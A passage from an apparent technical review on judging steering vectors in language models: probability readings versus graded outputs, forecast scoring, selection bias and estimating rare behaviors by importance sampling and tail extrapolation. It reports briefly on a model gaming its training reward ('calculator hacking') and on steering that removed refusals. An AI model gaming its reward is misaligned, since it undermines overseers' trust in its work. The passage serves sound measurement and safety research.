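A grader can miss a small real effect, or create a false one by misreading damaged text. Hundia and colleagues warn that a grader can score nonsense as hallucination, so they accepted a steering strength only if at least 29 of 32 answers were reasonably fluent. Raj's hallucination scores rose in both steering directions and could include such errors. Grading a sample by hand would show whether they do.

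Small samples can also miss real effects, so an unchanged sampled rate is evidence against an effect only if the sample was large enough to detect one of the expected size.

#### Finding the cause in a particular case

When the two scores disagree, a researcher can go from one to the other in steps, as Yang and colleagues did for editing. The same vector, layer and strength should stay in place throughout:

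1. Read the full probability of the answer letter, without renormalizing.
2. Sample the letter at temperature 1. Apart from sampling noise, this must give the same result, so a difference points to an error in the code or the prompt.
3. Let the model reply freely to the same lettered question, and have a grader read its choice.
4. Remove the options and grade the behavior in the full reply.
5. Switch to the decoding settings that users will have.

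The step at which the effect shrinks or grows points to the cause. A drop at the third step means the model's own opening words matter, and a drop at the fourth suggests the effect depends on the options. The drop at the fourth step could also come from the grader, whose task changes there from reading a choice to judging a behavior, so a person should grade some outputs from both steps. The causes can also interact. In the editing study, the loss from removing teacher forcing was 4 or 19 points depending on whether the prompt included instructions, so it is worth repeating the most important step with a second prompt before estimating its share of the gap.

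## Testing the probability reading as a forecast of behavior

Comparing the two scores step by step can show why they disagree. To rely on probability readings for many more prompts, a researcher also needs to know how large the readings' errors are and whether a correction would remove them. The researcher can learn both by scoring each reading as a forecast of the graded outputs, as meteorologists score rain forecasts.

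### The procedure

The researcher first fixes the vector, steering strength, decoding settings and grader, and sets aside prompts that played no part in choosing them. The test then has five steps:

1. Record the reading for every prompt, from both the unsteered and the steered model.
2. Sample outputs from both models and grade each one 1 or 0. Pair each grade with the reading for the same prompt and model.
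3. Sort the pairs into groups with similar readings, and find the share of outputs in each group that show the behavior.
4. Plot these shares against the readings, with one diagram for each model.
5. Compute the Brier and log scores, and compare them with the scores of two simple forecasts. One gives every prompt the overall rate, and the other assumes that steering changed nothing.

The grades used to test the probability reading must not depend on it. When Mráz and Shenk's program could not determine which option an answer chose, it compared the two options' log-probabilities instead. They left those cases out of their reported choice rates. A forecast test should also exclude them, because including them would partly test the reading against itself.

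Pooling the two models can also give a false impression of accuracy. Suppose the behavior occurs in 10 percent of outputs without steering and 70 percent with it, on every prompt, and the readings are 0.1 and 0.7. The pooled Brier score is 0.15, well below the 0.24 for a constant forecast of 40 percent, even though the readings within each model are the same for every prompt.

### Reliability diagrams and Murphy's decomposition

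Suppose a researcher samples one output from a steered model for each of 100 prompts. Fifty prompts have a reading of 0.2, and 5 of their outputs (10 percent) show the behavior. The other fifty have a reading of 0.8, and 25 of their outputs (50 percent) show it. The overall rate is 30 percent.

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the reading, so calibrated readings lie on the diagonal. Both points here lie below it, which means the readings are too high. The readings are still informative, because the behavior is more common where they are higher.

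Each point also needs an error bar. If the true rate were 20 percent, a group of 50 outputs would contain 5 or fewer positives about 5 percent of the time, so chance could explain the gap at the lower reading. The gap at the higher reading is more than five standard errors.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms that correspond to features of this diagram:

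$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (r_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ outputs, all with the reading $r_k$. In that group, $o_k$ is the share of outputs that show the behavior, and $\bar{o}$ is the share across all $N$ outputs.

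| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | ½(0.2 − 0.1)² + ½(0.8 − 0.5)² | 0.05 |
| Resolution | ½(0.1 − 0.3)² + ½(0.5 − 0.3)² | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.21 | 0.22 |

The reliability term is a penalty, so a higher value is worse, and it is zero for calibrated readings. It is unrelated to Braun's reliability measure, which is the share of questions that steering moves the wrong way. Resolution improves the score when readings separate prompts with high rates of the behavior from prompts with low rates. Uncertainty depends only on how common the behavior is, and it equals the Brier score of forecasting the overall rate for every prompt.

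The reading scores 0.22 and the overall rate scores 0.21, so the reading does slightly worse even though it ranks the two groups correctly. On the diagram, a group improves on the overall rate if its point is vertically closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line at 0.30, the overall rate. The group at 0.2 improves on it, since its point is 0.10 from the diagonal and 0.20 from the line, but the group at 0.8 does worse, since its point is 0.30 from the diagonal and 0.20 from the line.

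If the researcher recalibrates the readings by replacing 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 with 0.5, the reliability term falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.17. Resolution does not change, because the same prompts remain grouped together. Recalibration cannot distinguish between prompts that have the same reading but different rates of the behavior.

Real readings take many values, so the researcher would fit a curve. A common choice is to model the log-odds of the behavior as a linear function of the log-odds of the reading. In this example, the line has an intercept of −1.10 and a slope of 0.79. The same method turns a logit difference or a per-token log-probability, which are not probabilities of the behavior, into a forecast that the researcher can score. It can also correct for decoding settings. For example, in a choice between two letters, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so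 the slope would be 2. The researcher should fit the curve on some prompts and score it on others, because scoring it on the same prompts would overstate the improvement.

The decomposition needs reasonably large groups. If the researcher sorted 100 outputs into ten groups of ten, even calibrated readings would show a reliability penalty of about 0.017, assuming an average within-group variance of 0.17. Chance would also inflate the resolution term by a similar amount. When readings within a group differ, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

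With only one output per prompt, the test also can't show whether a better reading is possible. The 50 percent rate in the upper group could mean that every prompt there shows the behavior half the time, in which case no forecast can average a Brier score below 0.25 for the group. It could also mean that half of the prompts always show the behavior and half never do. A reading that separated those prompts would lower the Brier score for the whole test from 0.17 to 0.045. Sampling several outputs per prompt would distinguish the two cases.

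### Skill against two simple forecasts

A skill score expresses how much a forecast improves on a reference. Gneiting and Raftery give the general form, in which 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than the reference. Because a perfect Brier score is 0, it reduces to

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{ref}}}$$

Skill relative to the overall rate equals the difference between resolution and reliability, divided by uncertainty. In the example, skill is −0.05 for the reading and 0.19 after recalibration.

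The no-change forecast predicts that each prompt will keep the behavior rate it had without steering. Suppose the unsteered model has a reading of 0.2 on 80 prompts, where it shows the behavior in 10 percent of outputs, and a reading of 0.8 on another 20, where it shows the behavior in 50 percent. Steering then raises the reading from 0.2 to 0.8 on 30 prompts, and the model shows the behavior in 50 percent of its outputs on those prompts too.

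| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading as it stands | 0.220 | −0.64 |
| No change from the unsteered model | 0.218 | −0.66 |
| Overall rate for every prompt | 0.210 | −0.61 |
| Recalibrated reading | 0.170 | −0.51 |

In this example, steering raises the true rate from 18 to 30 percent, but the unadjusted reading does slightly worse on the Brier score than a forecast of no change. It does better on the log score, and no conclusion should rest on a difference this small.

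The comparison with the overall rate is also uncertain. The researcher computes the difference between the two forecasts' scores for each output, then takes the mean and its standard error. The mean difference is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.036, so 100 outputs are too few to tell which forecast is better. The recalibrated reading beats the overall rate by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.017. That is stronger evidence, although part of the gain comes from fitting and scoring on the same outputs.

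The reference forecasts need as much care as the probability reading. The steered model's overall rate is a demanding standard for a reading meant to replace grading, because a researcher can learn that rate only by grading outputs. The forecast of no change requires an estimate of each prompt's unsteered rate $R$, and estimating $R$ from $K$ outputs adds $R(1-R)/K$ to the forecast's expected Brier score. At a rate of 10 percent, a single output adds 0.09 and ten outputs add 0.009. A reading can therefore appear skillful only because the unsteered rates were estimated from too few outputs.

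Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores only on the same set of cases, because some cases are easier to predict than others. They also note that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For a single output with a true probability of 0.5 and a reference forecast of 0.2, the reference's squared error is 0.64 if the behavior occurs and 0.04 if it does not. The skill score divides by that error, so an output without the behavior counts 16 times as much as one with it, and the forecast with the best expected skill is 0.06 rather than the true 0.5.

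Murphy showed that the gain in Brier skill score from shading forecasts in this way becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A researcher with many small batches, such as ten outputs for each of 50 concepts, should therefore average the Brier scores over all the batches and calculate a single skill score, because averaging 50 separate skill scores would again reward shading.

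### Does the calibration survive steering?

If a calibration curve fitted on the unsteered model also worked after steering, researchers could grade one set of outputs and then evaluate many vectors from their probability readings. In the example, the curve converts a reading of 0.2 to a behavior rate of 0.1, and a reading of 0.8 to a rate of 0.5. With 50 prompts at each reading after steering, it predicts an overall rate of 30 percent, which the steered outputs would have to match.

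That prediction is correct if the model now shows the behavior half the time on the 30 prompts whose readings rose. But the readings would be the same if the vector had raised only the readings and left the behavior on those prompts at 10 percent.

| | Vector changes the behavior | Vector changes only the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among prompts reading 0.8 | 50% | 26% |
| Overall rate predicted by the old curve | 30% | 30% |
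| Overall rate observed | 30% | 18% |
| Brier score of the recalibrated reading | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Skill over the overall rate | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Skill over no change | 0.22 | −0.39 |

The Brier score is also the same in both cases, because a forecast of 0.5 is wrong by the same amount whichever outcome occurs. Only the comparison with simple forecasts shows the failure. Skill over no change is the most informative figure here because it directly tests whether the shift in the reading predicts a shift in behavior.

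Two findings give some reason to expect a stable relationship between letter probabilities and sampled replies on lettered questions. Tan and colleagues justified their use of logit differences partly by earlier evidence that a reply beginning with A or B usually stays consistent with that letter. They also found that A and B consistently had the two highest logits on their multiple-choice prompts. Neither finding covers free text without options, and steering could weaken the link between the letter and the rest of the reply.

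Existing results give reasons to doubt that the probability reading forecasts behavior. The hallucination vectors that Raj tested raised the free-text grade under both negative and positive steering, while the forced-choice probability generally moved in opposite directions under the two. No calibration curve that always rises with the reading could fit both results. A curve fitted without steering would also fail for the published refusal vector, which moved the letter but not the free text. These comparisons use averages and don't pair each reading with sampled outcomes, so they cannot show how often a curve would fail. Until more researchers run the paired test, a new vector needs its own graded sample.

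### Why selecting successful cases spoils the test

Checking the probability reading only on prompts where steering appeared to work rewards bad forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, a forecaster who always predicts disaster looks best. They cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official in 2012 for not warning the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

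Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a simulation. One forecaster knows the true average for each case and predicts it. An "extremist" adds 2.5 to that average every time. Over all cases, the first forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist has 6.96. On the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the first forecaster's error is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61, so the extremist appears better.

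The same thing happens in the steering example if the researcher keeps only the 30 outputs that show the behavior. The original reading then has a Brier score of 0.14, the recalibrated reading has 0.34, and a constant forecast of 1 has a perfect 0. This selection reverses the correct ranking because it removes the outputs that would count against high readings.

Giving successes extra weight has a milder form of this effect. If each output with the behavior counts three times, the forecast that scores best on average for a true rate of 30 percent is 56 percent. Lerch and colleagues describe proper scores that emphasize a chosen range of outcomes without creating this incentive. In several of their simulations, however, the ordinary log score was at least as good at detecting which forecast was better.

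Selecting prompts by their probability reading does not bias the test. A researcher can limit the test to prompts with readings above 0.5, because a calibrated forecast should be right on average within any range of its own values. Selecting by a feature fixed before sampling, such as topic, also avoids the bias.

Routine data cleaning can select examples by their outcome. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) dropped every pair of prompt and concept whose unsteered output already showed the concept. This is reasonable for testing whether steering can introduce something new, but the filter can create an apparent effect, as the coherence filter of Nguyen and colleagues could. For example, if a prompt produces the behavior half the time and the steering vector does nothing, the prompt passes the filter half the time. When it passes, half of its steered outputs still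 show the behavior, which looks like a rise from 0 to 50 percent. Sampling new unsteered outputs after filtering would show that nothing had changed.

### Choosing between interventions

A researcher who only needs to choose a layer, strength or vector can accept poor calibration, as long as the probability reading ranks the candidates correctly. To test this, the researcher measures each candidate's average reading and sampled rate on the same prompts, then compares the two rankings. The result is weak evidence when there are few candidates. With seven candidates, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

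When the aim is to pick one candidate, a more useful measure is the share of the possible gain that the choice captures:

$$\frac{\text{chosen} - \text{unsteered}}{\text{best} - \text{unsteered}}$$

This calculation has the same form as a skill score, with the unsteered model as the reference. A similar calculation for the seven layers Mráz and Shenk compared shows that choosing a layer by log-probability gap would have achieved 43 percent of the largest available change in written choices.

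Im and Li found that the two scores agreed more closely when used to compare methods for building vectors. The mean-difference vector came first on most behaviors in both formats, so a researcher using either score would have chosen it as the general method.

Hundia and colleagues ranked layers without using output probabilities. For each layer, they projected the activations of matching and non-matching training examples onto the steering vector, and measured how far apart the two groups were:

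$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}^+ - \text{mean}^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}^+ + \text{var}^-)}}$$

The superscripts mark the matching and non-matching groups. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs for each behavior. Testing only the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15. In forced choice, this smaller search achieved a median of 97 percent of the best gain. In graded free text, the median was between 90 and 100 percent, depending on which tokens the activations came from.

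Some layer choices were poor, which the medians don't show. On hallucination questions, the layer with the highest $d'$ raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer raised it to 0.80. On sycophancy, the layer with the highest $d'$ lowered the same model's score from 0.86 to 0.82. The three-layer method reduces testing but still requires some, because it used validation results to make its final choice.

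### Predicting steering success from internal signals

Several researchers have tried to use a model's internal state to predict whether steering will succeed. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from an earlier layer, to measure how often the correct next token ranked first at each layer. The test covered 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, such as Europe and Asia. The highest rate across layers predicted how far steering could raise the target token's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models.

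Billa's target was therefore another probability reading. Part of the correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts that the logit lens read correctly more than 10 percent of the time, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, which have only 9 and 12 such concepts. It stays at 0.84 or higher on the two Qwen models and Llama 8B.

The only evidence about free text is a set of demonstrations. Steering Gemma-2-2B toward "Paris" at the recommended layer made it place Big Ben in Paris, whereas steering at the middle layer had no effect. In another, steering at the recommended layer removed refusals from a small Llama model, but stronger steering made the text repetitive. These examples show that the method can find a layer that changes text, but not how often it does.

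Billa also found that a trained classifier could separate the concepts with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering did nothing. This is compatible with the success of $d'$ because a classifier can use any direction in the activations, whereas $d'$ measures separation along the direction that the researcher will add.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steered two Gemma 2 models toward nine concepts, starting from the prompt "I think", and had language models grade each output for the concept and for coherence. They predicted the product of the two grades from variables including steering strength, the entropy of the next-token distribution, and the distance between the token distribution implied by the activations and the one implied by the steering vector.

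A regression model explained 47 percent of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's grades and 54 percent in Gemini's. These percentages are skill scores, because they measure how much smaller the model's squared error is than the error from always predicting the average grade. Since steering strength was one of the predictors, some of the skill may come from the fact that very strong steering damages text. Comparing the model with a forecast based on strength alone would show how much the internal signals add.

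The result is closer to a diagnosis than a forecast because Jafari and colleagues computed the signals over the same 30 generated tokens that the graders read. They tested on held-out experiments, but one prompt and nine concepts are too few to show that the method works for new prompts or a wide range of behaviors. In a separate check of 72 steering conditions, the graders' scores correlated at 0.84, but Gemini's averaged 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.22, so a forecast calibrated to one grader would be biased for the other.

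Fan and colleagues ran a stronger test of whether the result of steering can be predicted before the output is complete. They steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts and generated 1.4 million outputs. GPT-5-nano labeled each output as a success, as missing the concept, or as too damaged to answer the prompt. On a sample of 600 outputs, its labels agreed with human annotation at a kappa of 0.83. The predictor compared steered and unsteered activations over at most the first six generated tokens.

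For mean-difference vectors, the predictor reached a macro-F1 of about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 new ones. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results so that common and rare labels count equally. The predictor recognized 87 to 93 percent of the damaged outputs but mistook 20 to 37 percent of the successes for outputs without the concept. A developer could use it to reject excessive steering early, but it is less dependable for predicting whether the behavior will appear.

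Fan and colleagues then used the predicted probability of success to decide which strengths to try first. Trying up to 20 strengths per prompt, they found a successful one about 98 percent as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating 11 percent as many tokens. This shows that the predictions rank strengths well, but not that they are calibrated, because a search that stops at the first success can still work when every predicted probability is too high.

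Hundia and colleagues tried to predict success on individual examples from where an output's activation lay along the steering direction. In forced choice, this worked for behaviors with a high $d'$ but failed for those with a low $d'$. In graded free text, the results were inconsistent across behaviors, models and ways of building the vector, even though $d'$ could still be used to choose good layers there.

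## Scoring behaviors too rare to sample

A researcher can test a probability reading against graded outputs only if some of those outputs show the behavior. Suppose steering raises a behavior's rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the researcher samples 1,000 outputs per condition. The chance of seeing no cases is $(1-R)^{1000}$, where $R$ is the rate, which gives 90 percent without steering and 37 percent with it. In a third of such experiments, both conditions show zero cases and the researcher misses the tenfold rise. The sample-size formula used for ordinary rates gives about 10,600 outputs per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise.

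### What zero cases allow

A sample without any cases still puts an upper limit on the rate. The 95 percent limit is the rate at which an empty sample would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-R)^n = 0.05, \qquad R \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$. Zero cases in 1,000 outputs rule out rates above 0.3 percent, but both rates in the example are below that. Showing that a rate is under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs with no cases. Scholten and colleagues use the general version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers samples that contain cases. One case in 1,000 outputs raises the limit to 0.47 percent.

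Grading errors matter more when a behavior is rare. If a grader wrongly flags 1 output in 1,000 and the behavior occurs in 1 in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flagged outputs are false alarms. A person should therefore read every flagged output, which is feasible because there are few.

Larger samples don't correct errors caused by differences between the test and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI regenerated replies in real ChatGPT conversations with models about to be released. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and set 3 in 100,000 as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new misbehavior. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed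 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

### The probability of one fixed output

A probability reading has no trouble with small numbers. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) computed how likely a model was to reproduce a given passage from its training data. A single query gives the passage's probability $P$. The number of outputs needed to see the passage at least once with probability $c$ is then

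$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-P)}$$

It takes about 23,000 sampled outputs to have a 90 percent chance of seeing a passage whose probability is 1 in 10,000. Hayes and colleagues computed the probabilities of 250 Wikipedia passages and checked them by sampling 1,000 outputs for each. The computed and sampled values matched.

Most behaviors, however, can appear in many different outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability of one specific sentence of harmful chemical instructions. That probability is only a lower bound on the probability of the behavior, because it leaves out paraphrases. Adding the probabilities of other complete outputs that show the behavior raises the bound, but nobody can list them all.

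A change in the lower bound can also be misleading, as in this invented example.

| Cases per million outputs | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen wording | 1 | 10 |
| All other wordings | 99 | 90 |
| The behavior as a whole | 100 | 100 |

The chosen wording becomes ten times as likely, but the behavior is as common as before. The log score would still increase a lot, because it gives so much weight to small probabilities.

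### Importance sampling

To cover every wording, the researcher has to sample, but not necessarily from the model being scored. Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior often, and then corrects for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use steering to make the proposal:

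1. Build a steering vector toward the behavior and add it to a copy of the model.
2. Sample $k$ outputs $y_i$ from the steered copy and grade each one, with $g(y_i) = 1$ if it shows the behavior and 0 if not.
3. Compute the probability of each positive output under the original model, $P(y_i \mid x)$, and under the steered copy, $Q(y_i \mid x)$.
4. Weight each positive output by the ratio of the two and average over all $k$ outputs:

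$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\, g(y_i)$$

An output that the steered copy produces 2,000 times as often as the original model counts as 1/2,000 of a case. On average, the estimate equals the true rate, provided the steered copy can produce every output that the original model can.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the steered copy shows the behavior in 20 percent of its outputs, and every positive output has the same weight of 0.0005. With 500 outputs, the standard error is about 9 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million outputs for the same precision.

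Real weights are far from equal, and when the proposal rarely produces some wordings, the estimate can be far off in almost every run even though it is correct on average. Suppose the behavior has two equally likely wordings, each with a probability of 0.00005 in the original model. The steered copy produces the first in 20 percent of its outputs and the second in one output per million. Almost every run of 500 outputs will contain only the first wording, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. About one run in 2,000 will include the second wording, which has a weight of 50, and give an estimate 1,000 times too high.

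Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the proposal close to the original model. They mix the two models' token probabilities at each step, or steer only the first part of the output, and they search for the settings that should give the most stable weights. They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five chat models, comparing estimates from 1,000 weighted outputs per request with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two estimates generally agreed, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each behavior.

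This comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion, because 10,000 ordinary outputs usually contain no examples of a behavior much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Each estimate also applies to a single prompt, so a steering vector that looks safe on one wording of a request may fail on another. Rewording one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 0.19.

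To score a steering vector this way, a researcher could grade one set of outputs and weight it twice, once for the unsteered model and once for the steered one. This saves grading, but if the proposal uses the vector being tested, it may cover the steered model's wordings better than the unsteered model's. The estimate for the unsteered model would then usually be too low, and the vector's effect would look too large. The researcher could check for this by repeating the estimate with a proposal built with a different vector or by prompting.

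### Testing the estimators

Checking estimates of very small probabilities requires cases where the true probability is known. Wu and Hilton created such cases in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small models of one, two and four layers. They measured how often a given token was the model's highest-scoring next token on random inputs. They used 4.3 billion inputs to obtain true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling over inputs did best, followed by activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and extends it to values that the sample doesn't contain. Both beat ordinary sampling. The test covered only single tokens under greedy decoding.

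Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat{R}$ of a true probability $R$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is based on a proper scoring rule:

$$\frac{R}{\hat{R}} - \ln\frac{R}{\hat{R}} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite loss. Because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those probabilities in practice. Their loss stays finite at zero and lets the researcher choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. Their new method usually did best when they penalized both kinds of error about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it when they penalized underestimates heavily. An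 underestimate is usually the worse error when steering is meant to prevent serious harm.

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by reaching it in stages. For example, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is the product of four stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each. At each stage, the researcher keeps the samples closest to the event, generates variations that stay at least as close, and raises the threshold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a new form of this method to prompts to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive replies. It needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's probabilities. Splitting requires a graded measure such as length, because yes/no labels can't show which of two negative outputs is closer to the behavior.

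In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study the rarest events with known probabilities. They make the proposal by changing the model's weights instead of its activations, and they limit the changes when the importance weights become too uneven. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need starting examples of the behavior. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million that depend on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 outputs per estimate, 95 percent of the estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. That would be accurate enough to detect a thousandfold effect of steering, but the error could hide a tenfold effect.

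### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Importance sampling estimates the risk on a given prompt. A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 prompts will be after testing only 1,000. Jones and colleagues answer this by extending the upper tail of the tested prompts:

1. Measure the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the behavior.
2. Convert it to the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with $p$.
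3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln s = a\psi + b$, where $s$ is the share of test prompts that score at least $\psi$.
4. Set $s = 1/n$ to find the score that only one prompt in $n$ should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, predicts a straight line for a wide class of distributions. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 2/3. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then reach about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017.

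Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a fixed harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72 percent of cases. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

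They also ran a smaller test that allowed for different wordings. They sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this test left out the rarest cases, because 100 outputs are too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

To compare a steered and an unsteered model, a researcher would fit a line to each and compare the forecasts. These forecasts are typically off by a factor of 50, so a tenfold difference between them is weak evidence that the models differ. Using the same prompts for both models may cancel part of the error, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use, and replacing a few of the ten riskiest prompts can move the line considerably.

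### Unlearning under repeated sampling

Tests of unlearning can miss leaks when they ignore unlikely outputs. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. When they sampled, the upper bound on the leak rate exceeded 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. The actual rates may be lower than these bounds, but 1,024 outputs without a leak would have given a bound of only 0.3 percent.

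*Leak@k* measures the chance that at least one of $k$ outputs leaks. If $c$ of $n$ sampled outputs leak, the estimate for one question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ outputs that contain a leak. The paper sampled 200 outputs per question about fictitious authors. The table shows averages at temperature 1 without truncation.

| Model | One output | 128 outputs |
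|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| After NPO, a common unlearning method | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| After RULE, the paper's own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained model is an essential control because it never saw the facts. Even so, at least one of its 128 answers matched the right one on 62 percent of questions, presumably through lucky guesses or grading errors. NPO scored 12 percentage points higher, and only that difference suggests that knowledge remained. RULE scored far below the control, so the RULE model may have learned to avoid the correct answers, which is different from never having known them.

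A score near zero also needs an upper limit. If none of the 200 outputs leaks, the formula gives zero for every $k$. But the sample is also consistent with a leak rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, 128 outputs would contain at least one leak about 85 percent of the time.

The paper traces many leaks to the first token of the removed answer. Greedy decoding never picks this token, but once sampling does, the rest of the answer follows with high probability. A researcher who knew where to look could detect the risk without sampling by measuring that token's probability. Later tests also use sampling, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes plain sampling among its methods for recovering removed knowledge.

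### When truncation removes the tail

Decoding settings can also make a large probability shift irrelevant to users. Suppose steering raises a token's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a gain of 6.9 in log-probability. If the model samples with top-p 0.9 and the probabilities of more likely tokens add up to at least 0.9 both before and after steering, the token can't appear in either case. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls such tokens unreachable.

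*Leak@k* found this effect in unlearned models. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on the questions about fictitious authors barely changed as the number of outputs grew, even at temperature 1. It rose clearly when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2. On a second dataset of news articles, temperature also mattered, though less than top-p.

A token can also start appearing in outputs suddenly, when its probability crosses the sampler's cutoff. Min-p truncation keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one. With a fraction of 0.05 and a top token at 0.80, the cutoff is 0.04. Steering that raises a token from 0.001 to 0.039 changes nothing for users, but raising it to 0.041 makes it appear in more than 4 percent of outputs.

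The order of the decoding steps also matters. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that top-p and min-p depend on whether the software applies temperature before or after truncation, and that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, truncates first by default. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a top-p of 0.85 and a temperature of 2, truncating first removes the third token. Applying temperature first changes the probabilities to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so all three tokens remain.

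To find out what users can see, the researcher should apply the deployed decoding settings at every token before multiplying the probabilities. Hayes and colleagues give an example of a memorized passage that greedy decoding could never produce because one of its tokens ranked second. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens produced it with a probability of 16.2 percent. If the settings exclude any token of an output, that output's probability is zero, although other wordings of the behavior may still be possible. When users can choose their own decoding settings, as they can with any model they run themselves, the researcher should also report the probability without truncation.

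## Ruling out changes that raise the score without changing the behavior

A score can rise for reasons unrelated to the behavior. If steering doubles a refusal score, the model may be refusing more harmful requests. It may also be refusing every request, favoring the letter B, or writing text so damaged that the grader misreads it. A real change in behavior should pass four tests:

1. It exceeds what an equal disturbance in a random direction produces. The researcher scores many random vectors in the same way and compares the results.
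2. It follows the direction of steering. Reversing the vector should lower the score, unless the score is already near its minimum.
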